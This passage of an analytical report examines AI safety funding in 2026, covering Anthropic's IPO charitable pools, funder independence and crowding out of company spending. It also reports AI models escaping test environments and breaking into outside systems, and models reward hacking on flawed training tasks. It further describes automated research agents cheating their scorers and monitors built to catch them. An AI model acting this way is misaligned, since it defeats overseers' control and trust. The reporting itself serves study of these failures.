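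The OpenAI Foundation also shows how much smaller grants can be than the fortune behind them. The non-profit owns about a quarter of OpenAI, which investors valued at around $850 billion in early 2026, so its stake was worth over $200 billion on paper. It planned to commit $1 billion across all its programmes within a year. By late September it had approved agreements for more than $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million, according to a report in *Inside Philanthropy* that Manifund cites. Curing diseases is one of its main programmes, so only part of the $200 million can have gone to AI safety. Even the full $250 million that Manifund expects for 2026 would be about 0.1% of the stake's value.

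One reason for the gap is that few people are available to choose the recipients. Manifund estimates that the funders in the table have about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety. At the 2026 level of spending, each staff member would be responsible for about $13 million. At the OpenAI Foundation, where Manifund could identify only three people working on AI resilience, the figure would be more than $80 million.

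Several funders fell behind in 2026. Schmidt Sciences closed two calls for safety proposals in May and was due to decide over the summer, but had announced no winners by 1 November. The head of the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds admitted that its 2026 round had caused confusion and delays. Some applications that its evaluators wanted to fund went no further. In an Associated Press report carried by KSL, Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, said that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

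A funder can give away more money by making larger grants. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a $160 million grant to a single organisation, Resolution. In September it invited people to found new safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. BlueDot instead makes very small grants quickly, with an average wait of five days for those of up to $20,000. Both approaches still require judgement. A bad $160 million grant wastes a lot at once, while making small grants can mean assessing many applications. The first round of grantmaking.ai, a new scheme housed at Manifund, had $1 million to give, received 581 applications and funded 33 of them.

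### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. A month earlier, Olson (2026) had predicted in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create the world's largest charitable organisations. Anthropic's charitable money is in four pools, and the table values each at the issue price. The figures for the staff pledges and the matching shares are converted from TechCrunch estimates, which used a price of about $95 a share.

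| Pool | Shares | Value at $83 | What could stop or delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | about 1.35 billion | $112 billion | Founders may withdraw; lock-up of up to a year |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | No timetable for spending |
| Staff pledges | about 240 million | $20 billion | Staff may not follow through; lock-up of up to 180 days |
| Company matching | over 550 million | $46 billion | Depends on staff making their gifts |

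The founders' pledges are the largest pool and the least secure. Each of the seven has promised 80% of their personal shares, as chief executive Dario Amodei described in an essay in January 2026. In its filing, quoted by Canelakes, the company calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have not settled who will receive the money or when. The founders' lock-up can last until November 2027, although they may be able to sell some shares around the 180-day mark, in mid-May.

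The $112 billion roughly matches the filing. The share counts that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* took from the filing total about 1.70 billion, including some stock options, and 80 per cent of those shares at $83 each would be worth $113 billion. In October, Sataua valued the same pledge at $79.4 billion, using the price from the last private share sale. The founders had not increased their pledge since then, so the extra $33 billion came entirely from the higher share price. That gain could disappear just as quickly, since within a week of the listing the shares had traded both above $111 and below $83.

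The Public Benefit Fund is more secure because Anthropic has already given it 5% of the company in shares. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set level, which TechCrunch took to be the issue price. But the fund is Anthropic's wholly owned subsidiary, and the company has not yet explained in detail how the fund will be run. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for political donations or lobbying, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*.

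About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the matching programme. The company gives three shares for each share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each share a newer employee pledges. It had set aside more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. This pool may produce grants before the founders' pledges do, because staff have a shorter lock-up and the company's match gives them a strong reason to go through with their gifts.

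Anthropic has said that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good", according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. The four pools total about $248 billion, or a sixth of the company's value at the listing.

### How much might reach safety research

Nobody knows what share of this money will go to AI safety. According to UA.News, TechCrunch interviewed employees and charities and concluded that much of it would probably go to AI safety research and organisations connected with effective altruism. Effective altruism covers many causes besides AI. In the Associated Press report, the charities preparing for new donors include GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, and Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare.

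The movement's reach inside Anthropic is also hard to judge. More than 60 current and former employees have pledged at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can, according to Dagens PS, which cites the *Financial Times*. Even if all 60 still work there, they are only about one in ninety of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees. Far more employees have pledged shares, however, and a few senior people could hold most of the money.

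Anthropic's own recent commitments are mainly to causes other than long-term safety. Canelakes lists $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for placing early-career workers in charities to help them use AI, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. The first grants from the $50 million went to recipients such as a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme. Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but that was political spending, not research funding. Amodei's January essay warned about AI's risks in general, but it tied the founders' pledge to the economic ones, arguing that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences. The Public Benefit Fund might pay groups of people directly, such as workers whose jobs AI has affected.

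A worked example gives an idea of the possible size. The yearly amount for safety is the value of the pledge, multiplied by the share that the founders actually give, multiplied by the share of their gifts that goes to safety, and divided by the number of years over which they spend it. Suppose that the founders give everything they have promised, that 5% goes to long-term safety and that they spend it evenly over ten years:

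$112 billion × 100% × 5% ÷ 10 = $560 million a year

The 5% is an illustrative assumption. At that rate, the founders would give almost exactly as much each year as all the funders in Manifund's list gave in 2025. If only 1% went to safety, they would give $112 million a year, which would still place them among the largest funders. Coefficient Giving, which draws on similar ideas about charity, spent about a third of its money on AI safety in 2025. If the founders did the same, they would give about $3.7 billion a year, twice the total expected from everyone in 2026. If they honoured only half of the pledge, each of these amounts would halve.

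A broader estimate also suggests that even a small share of new giving from AI wealth could matter a great deal to the safety field. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe calculated in May 2026 that the value of the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to the amount people intend to give to charity. If 5% of that went to safety, it would be $1.85 billion a year. But people may not give as much as they intend to. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted in the same Associated Press report, thinks few technology executives have managed to give most of their wealth away, though he sees reasons to expect more urgency from AI donors.

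### Whether funders can stay independent of AI companies

A donor whose wealth is in AI shares loses money if governments hold the industry back. Suppose a foundation owns $10 billion of shares in an AI company, and a safety group asks it to support a campaign for a law delaying the release of new models. If the law reduced the share price by a tenth, the foundation would lose $1 billion that it could have spent on other grants. Even a director who cared only about safety would have a reason to hesitate. The group can see this too, and may ask for money for something less controversial.

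Giving shares away would not fully solve this problem at Anthropic. The founders together will control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a single special share. Sataua calculated that a founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still have a say in how the special share is voted. According to thezvi, Anthropic also gives staff a separate class of voting shares, almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged to charity, so employees who pledge shares gain some influence over the company.

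The OpenAI Foundation is even more closely tied to an AI company. Its main asset is its stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads its AI resilience team. These ties do not show that its grants will favour OpenAI, and there is no published list of grants to check. But an organisation that wanted to investigate OpenAI or argue for slowing it down would be unwise to count on the foundation for money.

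Some foundations have treated share ownership as a way to do good. In Observer's *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I* (2024), leaders of the Ford Foundation and the Omidyar Network explained why they had bought shares in Anthropic together with the Nathan Cummings Foundation. They expected a financial return, and they felt a responsibility to steer the technology in a good direction. The largest investors they named were Amazon, with $4 billion, and Google, with $2 billion, so a few foundations are unlikely to have much influence, especially now that the founders hold a majority of the votes.

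Tallinn's record is some evidence against the worry. He owns a stake in Anthropic, yet his stated priorities for grants include speed limits on AI, liability laws, certificates for data centres and off-switches. Any of these could reduce the value of an AI company. But he made a fortune before he invested in AI, and he depends less on the value of AI companies than an Anthropic employee whose wealth is nearly all in company shares.

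Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in private companies working on AI or biosecurity when it thinks they will reduce risks. On 22 October 2026 it announced that, by default, it and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, would keep no stake in those companies. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, so that they have no financial interest in companies that their AI policy grants might affect. The malaria charity has said Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

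The policy protects the organisation's judgement about laws, but it also means that safety research gains nothing when an investment does well. If Coefficient Giving invested $20 million in a company and the stake grew to $200 million, the profit would pay for mosquito nets. The optimistic claim relies on successful AI companies producing money for safety, but this major safety funder has deliberately sent the profits elsewhere.

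The couple moved their own early investment in Anthropic to a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not benefit personally, a spokesperson told *The New York Times*. They did not disclose which non-profit, so outsiders cannot tell whether the shares might eventually pay for safety grants, or who will decide.

The Astralis Foundation avoids the problem by restricting whose money it accepts. It takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy, and no single donor dominates its funds. Manifund's description of the rule does not mention outside investors, so someone who made a fortune from AI shares without working in the industry could apparently still give. Astralis supports safety work in Europe and Asia, and is considering whether to fund oversight of AI companies, where money from those companies would be especially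 awkward. It has grown quickly without that money, but as Anthropic's staff become able to give in 2027, it will be turning away what could be one of the largest new sources of safety funding.

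## Safety research that AI companies pay for themselves

Money from AI products can also fund safety research directly, without going through a donor. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic employ safety researchers, let them study unreleased models and give them compute. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on this work.

### From sales to a safety team

AI companies pay for research with money from customers and investors, and Anthropic came to rely much less on investors within a year. In the first half of 2025, it made an operating loss of $2.14 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Customers covered only about 35% of its operating costs. A year later, after the thirteenfold rise in revenue, the loss was $693 million and customers covered about 96%. Anthropic's safety researchers therefore now depend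 mainly on its sales rather than on investors' hopes for the company.

Safety researchers at an AI company compete for compute with the rest of the company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including at least $5.93 billion on training, research and running Claude internally. But Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose the split. If safety researchers used 1% of that $5.93 billion, their compute cost about $59 million in six months, more than the entire UK Alignment Project. At 10%, it cost $593 million, more than all the funders on Manifund's list gave in 2025.

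*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) makes a rough count of staff and suggests that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* calculates the share of companies' publications that concern safety, but warns that this share may have little to do with how much effort they put into safety. By this measure, a company that publishes its safety work and keeps its capability research secret will look more devoted to safety than it is.

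Even with full accounts, it would be unclear which spending counts as safety research. Developers commonly train a language model by collecting people's judgements of its answers and rewarding it for the kind of answer people prefer. This makes the model more likely to do what a user asks, which is part of alignment, and also makes it a product people will pay for. An accountant could reasonably record the whole cost as either safety or product development.

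### What a customer would pay for

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that safety helps sales because businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). His argument is more convincing for some kinds of safety work than for others.

The argument that AI companies will pay for safety research themselves is most convincing for reliability. A law firm will stop using a model that invents court cases, and a bank won't let an AI agent read its email if a stranger can take control of the agent with a hidden instruction. We should expect companies to spend heavily on these problems without encouragement from donors.

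The commercial case for filters against misuse is less clear, because blocking a customer means losing a sale. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. On revenue of $33 billion in nine months, that is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of these customers were probably rival laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers, which Anthropic has its own reasons to stop. Lawsuits and new laws also make serious misuse expensive. But a company has less commercial reason to look for misuse that harms outsiders and that nobody traces back to the company.

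Customers rarely see monitoring or interpretability research, so a company's interest in it depends on how much the company fears an expensive failure. Spending should therefore rise after accidents, and the events of 2026 broadly fit this. Before its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic relied mostly on correctly configured test environments to contain them, and it generally reviewed only a sample of the records after tests finished. It then built a program that blocks escape attempts as they happen and alerts a person. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI introduced tools meant to warn staff of worrying behaviour within 30 minutes, with an automatic pause if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time.

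Customers don't pay AI companies to solve problems that would arise only in far more capable systems. For example, nobody yet knows how people could check the work of a system that was much better at a subject than they were. A company might study such problems because its leaders worry about superintelligence or because it wants to attract researchers who do. Commercial incentives alone would lead it to spend little on this work, and to cut it first when chips are scarce.

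### OpenAI's 20% promise

OpenAI tested that prediction in 2023, when it promised to use 20% of the compute it had secured for aligning superintelligence. Its new "superalignment" team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, hoped to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and have it do much of the alignment work.

According to Kahn's (2024) sources in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the team never received the promised compute. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team was using far less than 20%. A team member gave a similar account in a report on the news site OODA Loop, saying that the team asked for a fraction of the promised compute and OpenAI often refused.

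According to Quartz, one of Kahn's sources said OpenAI had not made clear whether it had promised 20% in each of four years or 5% a year for four years. If it meant 5% a year, the team could have had only 5% in the first year without OpenAI breaking its word. The only specific figure in circulation for the team's share is 1% to 2%, which would fall short even of that. It comes from daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarizes an article about an investigation by *The New Yorker*, so the number is third-hand.

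In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI closed the team, less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had increasingly "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August, including co-founder John Schulman.

All this is what we would expect if the commercial account is right. ChatGPT had greatly increased demand for chips, and OpenAI could use any chip it withheld from the team to serve customers or train the next model. The evidence comes mostly from unnamed people and from employees who had fallen out with the leadership, so it may be one-sided. But these sources agree that the team lacked compute, and OpenAI did not immediately respond when Quartz asked for comment.

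The episode also shows that a promised percentage means little unless it is clearly defined and someone can check it. A promise of a fixed number of chips per month, with an outside auditor, would have been much harder to interpret loosely.

### Anthropic gives up a pledge and moves its engineers

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Transformer reported that month that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy therefore lets Anthropic continue when a pause would put it at the greatest disadvantage. In thezvi's reading, the company takes a similar position in the October filing. It will let outside evaluators work inside it, but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

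Starting in early April, two months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also moved some researchers from training new models to security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had met them by early summer.

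The move began more than three months before Anthropic disclosed the July break-ins, but the company revealed it only on 31 August, so it was easy to mistake for a reaction to them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), for instance, reported it alongside the measures the company took after the break-ins.

The move must have been expensive, but a purely commercial company could also have wanted most of the work. Customers pay for reliability and privacy. Anthropic had recently developed Mythos, a model so capable that the company expected well-resourced attackers to try to steal it. A theft would have hurt the business as well as putting a dangerous model in the wrong hands. The 150 engineers were only about 3% of the staff Anthropic had by the autumn.

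Anthropic's changes to training are closer to long-term safety. They concern reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. If a task has a flaw, the model can learn to cheat, and it may go on cheating elsewhere. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing this kind of behavior. In April, it stopped all changes to its main set of training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. After the July incidents, it suspended higher-risk training for several weeks.

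Anthropic therefore slowed parts of its work several times in the same year it gave up the pledge. It deserves some credit for that, although it also had a commercial reason, since a model that cheats is a worse product. Giving up the pledge removed a standard that outsiders could hold the company to. If Anthropic restarts training too early, critics can disagree with its judgement but can no longer point to a broken promise.

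### Would the companies have paid anyway?

A donor may achieve very little by paying for safety work that companies already want. Suppose a company would spend $10 million to stop its agents from obeying hidden instructions. It expects any money beyond that to earn more in capability research. A donor gives $2 million to a university group, which solves part of the problem and publishes its method. The company can then get the same protection for $8 million, and may use the other $2 million to make its models more capable.

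In symbols, let S be the company's own spending, D the donor's money for the same work, and S* the total at which another dollar would be equally profitable in safety or capability research. The company will choose

S = S* − D

so the total, S + D, remains S* however much the donor gives, until D is larger than S*. The donor's money crowds out the company's. Much the same applies to a safety researcher who takes a company job that the company would otherwise have given to somebody equally good.

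For the argument to hold exactly, the company must care only about profit, notice the outside work, and cut its own budget to match. The outside work must also be a close substitute for what the company's staff would have done, and must not arrive much earlier. The argument is therefore strongest for things like filters against common attacks. It hardly applies to research on controlling superintelligence, where S* may be close to zero, or to work on verifying an international treaty.

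The July incidents probably raised S*, because companies could see how much an uncontrolled agent might cost them. This matters to donors with a lot of new money, because a monitoring project that would have added to safety work in 2025 might only replace a company's own project in 2027.

The best objection is that research can change how much safety a dollar buys. A company that stops 90% of attacks might find the remaining 10% too expensive to deal with. If a donor-funded university group discovers a method that halves the cost, the same company, still thinking only of profit, might decide to stop 99%. Its customers would be safer because of the donation, even if the company spent less than before. The equation therefore works much less well for money that pays for discoveries than for money that pays for more of the same work.

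Some work is also valuable because outsiders do it. Anthropic planned to have METR review its July incidents independently, and more spending on its own staff could not have produced an outside opinion. But a company may count a friendly outside review as part of its safety effort and do less itself. Without published budgets, nobody can measure how much crowding out happens.

A more radical version of the argument is that research that prevents small accidents may also remove the pressure to prepare for large ones, because visible accidents frighten companies and governments into doing more about safety. If that is right, donors should leave the safety of today's products to the companies and pay for political advocacy and more ambitious research. But this works only if the accidents stay small enough to recover from and governments respond to them sensibly, and a donor would find it hard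 to know either in advance.

### What company laboratories can do that others cannot

Anthropic has long maintained that leading on safety requires building advanced models as well as writing about them, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023. This argument justifies what the company wants to do anyway, but it has some merit. Outside researchers can question a finished model, but company researchers can also go back to an earlier point in its training, change something and see what happens.

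One of Anthropic's experiments after the July incidents depended on this kind of access. Its researchers trained a large model on 80 real training tasks that models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would give advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. This is good evidence that faulty training tasks can cause dangerous behaviour, and few outsiders could have obtained either the tasks or the model.

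Access does not guarantee that a company will find the danger in time. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release model checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as the incidents did.

Companies also have far more compute than other safety researchers, and they may be able to use it to make up for a shortage of people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them. They built AI agents to look for ways of training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. Two of those colleagues, Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had left OpenAI in 2024, so some of the superalignment team's programme continued at a competitor.

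In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested the idea on ten kinds of bad behaviour in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Some, such as making unsupported claims or revealing private information, already cause problems for customers. Others, such as deception and seeking power, would matter more in advanced systems.

For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it. After a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on several safety tests, and the agents could see one another's scores before trying again. They could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly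 damaged the small model's general abilities.

The score was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For example, a method that raised a model's test result from 40% to 70% would close half of the gap to a perfect score. According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. They also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

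The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had published on these problems and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. After about six hours on average, the agents' best method had beaten the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which people made proposals. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have done well by luck. Chen and colleagues did not consider this a direct comparison.

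In the study, each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, excluding the chips for training the small models. One person working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200. If a company can turn compute into useful research at anything like this price, its safety research will depend more on how it allocates compute and less on the shortage of safety researchers.

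In a further test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, using only around 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the finished model. The test covered ten behaviours and Anthropic's usual training has to deal with many more, so the result does not make most of that training unnecessary.

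The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported as best came from cheating, but an agent that hid its cheating better could do more damage.

A larger difficulty is that the agents worked on problems with measurable scores. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research consists of vague tasks on which people cannot easily tell good work from bad. On such tasks, agents might produce a convincing safety case with an error that neither they nor their supervisors notice, even if no agent intends any harm. The company would then release a dangerous model believing it was safe. Chen and colleagues accepted this limit and chose problems they could measure. Such problems tend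 to be the ones existing models already have, which companies also have the most reason to fix.

Chen and colleagues also expect harder alignment problems to take longer to study. Testing for a fault that appears only after an agent has worked for several days takes several days, so the agents cannot try 150 methods in a weekend. Capability research can use the same agents and often gets quicker feedback. By September 2026, Claude was writing 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code. According to Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*, the company warned investors in its filing that using AI to speed up its own research might increase its models' capabilities faster than it could develop matching safety measures.

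## Whether safety money keeps pace with spending on AI

Funding for safety research has grown quickly, but so has spending on AI. Donors who fear that AI is advancing too fast need to know which is growing faster. They also need to know how much research their money buys, because the boom that makes donors richer also raises researchers' salaries and the price of chips.

These are separate quantities. The safety ratio is spending on safety divided by spending on AI. Real safety effort is spending on safety divided by the cost of a researcher-year, which is what it costs to employ one researcher for a year and supply the compute that person needs:

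real safety effort = safety spending ÷ cost of a researcher-year

Suppose a group has $10 million a year and a researcher-year costs $250,000, of which $50,000 is for compute. The group can afford 40 researchers. A few years into a boom, its budget has doubled to $20 million, but pay has risen and compute now costs $125,000 per person, so a researcher-year costs $375,000. The group can now afford 53 researchers, about a third more than before. Half of the extra $10 million covers the higher cost of the original 40.

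### Safety grants and data centres

The easiest AI spending to track is capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which includes the data centres and chips that much of AI runs on. By the *Financial Times*'s count, the four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025 and, as of the spring, planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put their plans at $720 billion to $740 billion by the end of October.

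The table compares these sums with the safety grants on Manifund's list. The cautious figure for 2026 leaves out biosecurity and counts only the grants the OpenAI Foundation has said it is preparing.

| | Safety grants | Capital spending | Safety ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.57 billion | $410 billion | 0.14% |
| 2026, all expected grants | $1.85 billion | $720–740 billion | 0.25–0.26% |
| 2026, cautious figure | $1.58 billion | $720–740 billion | 0.21–0.22% |

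Safety grants roughly tripled in 2026 while capital spending grew by about 80%, so grants rose as a share of capital spending. That share had hardly changed from 2024 to 2025, even though Coefficient Giving doubled its commitments. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024, and Manifund's figures for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund bring that year's total to at most $245 million. Fitzgerald's comparison with 2024 implies capital spending of about $250 billion that year, so the four funders' grants equaled about 0.10% of it. In 2025 the same four gave about $447 million, or 0.11% of capital spending.

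The four companies' spending is also so much larger than safety funding that even small changes in it exceed all safety grants. Between January and October, the companies raised their plans for 2026 by roughly $80 billion, more than forty times the safety grants expected that year. Microsoft then cut its plan by $5 billion, more than two and a half times those grants, because outside suppliers were late in delivering data centre capacity.

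Safety funding will have a harder time keeping up if the AI boom continues. Bank of America estimates that the largest data centre operators could spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Safety grants would have to reach about $2.9 billion to stay at 0.25% of that spending. If Anthropic's founders gave 5% of their pledge to safety over ten years, the resulting $560 million a year would cover about half of the increase.

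Both sides of this ratio are imperfect measures. The grant figures leave out most of what governments and AI companies spend on safety, and the total for 2026 combines planned and committed money. By 1 November, Coefficient Giving's public lists showed only about $287 million in grants for the year, although they omit some of its largest, including the $160 million for Resolution. Some grants also cover more than one year. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, is to receive more than $70 million over two years.

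Capital spending is both too broad and too narrow a measure of spending on AI. It includes ordinary cloud storage and chips used to answer customers' questions, and a data centre built in 2026 will still be in use years later. But it leaves out the salaries of the people who design new models and any spending by companies outside the four.

Spending on capability research would be a fairer comparison, and Anthropic's compute spending gives a rough idea of it. By the Tom's Hardware estimate, the company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. All the safety grants expected for the full year come to less than a third of that. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, faster than safety grants grew even in 2026. So the safety ratio rose in 2026 if we divide by the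 capital spending of four large companies, but probably fell if we divide by Anthropic's compute spending. Anthropic has grown unusually fast, so the true figure for capability research as a whole may lie between the two.

### Safety's share of research papers

Counting papers avoids the problem of comparing grants with spending on buildings. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific research, trained a machine-learning model to identify safety articles in a large collection of English-language research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that about 45,000 such articles were published between 2018 and 2023, and that the yearly number grew by 312%. Safety still made up only about 2% of AI research, because AI research as a whole was growing too. The average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article,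 so safety research probably had more influence than its share of papers suggests.

ETO's latest figures, which cover 2019 to 2024, suggest that about 2.8% of AI articles are on safety. American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine, roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles in all.

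ETO's figure for safety's share rose from 2% to 2.8% in a year, but ETO changed its data and its classification of research fields in that time, so we can't conclude that the share itself rose. The American share of safety articles fell from 30% in one edition to 21% in the next. Changes in what researchers published could hardly explain that drop, because the two editions have five of their six years in common.

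ETO also defines safety very broadly, and its model sometimes counts articles that aren't about safety. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, is among the ten companies with the most safety articles, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not. Much of the research ETO counts is probably about the reliability of ordinary machines, so the 2% figure is a poor measure of work on long-term safety.

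Safety research has done much better at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. A language model classified all 55,794 papers accepted there since 2019 by title and abstract, using a narrower definition of safety that excluded fairness and general reliability. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. These conferences cover the kind of AI that companies are racing to build, whereas ETO also counts papers that apply AI to medicine and many other fields. Safety could therefore be growing quickly among people who study advanced models while remaining a tiny part of AI research overall.

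Most of the new conference papers do not come from the organisations that safety donors support. Of 954 safety papers from 2026 with available text, only 150 had a clear connection to a known safety organisation or funder. Some connections are easy to miss, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the boom has drawn many ordinary machine-learning researchers into safety work without safety grants. The ratio of grants to capital spending leaves out their work.

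### How many people work on safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical safety, and about 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. Its author had counted 300 and 100 in 2022, so the total grew by about 40% a year and the technical part by about 26%.

For each organisation, the author looked at its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then made what they called an intuitive guess. A model fitted to the data gave slower growth in technical staff, 21% a year, but it assumed that every organisation had its current number of staff from the day it opened, which made the early numbers too high and the growth too slow.

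One reader noticed that each new version of the count had raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the current figure might be 50% to 100% too low. Another compared the 21% with growth of perhaps 30% to 40% a year in the number of capability researchers. If both rates were right, the number of safety researchers would be rising but shrinking relative to the number of capability researchers. But both rates are rough, and the increase in safety staff since 2022 is close to or within the 30% to 40% range, depending on whether we include governance.

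The numbers for AI companies are especially uncertain. The 2025 count gave OpenAI 15 technical safety staff and Anthropic 40. In March 2026 Olson described investment in safety roles as looking like "a rounding error" beside the money spent on making AI more powerful. She roughly counted 373 safety staff at four companies, or 3.4% of their workforce, with around 200 of them at OpenAI. OpenAI did not hire 185 safety researchers in the six months between the counts, so the two must have used very different definitions of "safety", perhaps because one covered only full-time research teams and the other included people who make current products safer.

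### What a researcher-year costs

An AI boom raises researchers' pay because companies and safety groups want many of the same people. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed how common such offers were, and Altman had an interest in making a rival look desperate. At $250,000 per researcher-year, one bonus of that size would pay for 400 researcher-years of safety research.

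Offers like that go to a handful of people and barely affect what most safety groups pay, so advertised salaries are a better guide. In 2026 the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds offered engineers $250,000 to $350,000, according to Manifund. Schmidt Sciences offered $160,000 for a year's fellowship at its AI institute, with alignment among the preferred subjects. Some people will accept less than a company would pay because they think the work matters, but safety groups still have to offer enough for them to live near San Francisco or London.

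Competition for researchers began well before ChatGPT. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs went to work in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Compute also shifted toward industry, and companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. A university group that wants to study how an advanced model behaves may therefore need a company's permission as well as a grant.

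Safety grants roughly tripled in 2026, so real safety effort could have fallen only if the cost of a researcher-year had also roughly tripled, which is unlikely. If costs rose by half, a tripled budget would still buy twice as much research.

A more serious problem is that experienced researchers take years to train. Technical safety groups already have many junior applicants and too few senior people to supervise them. If the number of safety workers grew by 40% in 2026, as it had in recent years, grants per worker would about double (3 ÷ 1.4 = 2.1). Some of the extra money could usefully go on compute, and some will go unspent until organisations can hire. The rest may raise pay as safety groups compete for the same experienced people.

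AI could also reduce the cost of safety research. If agents like those Anthropic tested on alignment problems can do a large part of the work, counting human researchers will understate how much safety work is being done. However, capability researchers can use the same agents.

### Nvidia's gift of compute

Companies that profit from expensive compute can also give some of it away. On 14 October 2026 Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, pledged compute worth $250 million to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, to be provided at $50 million a year for five years.

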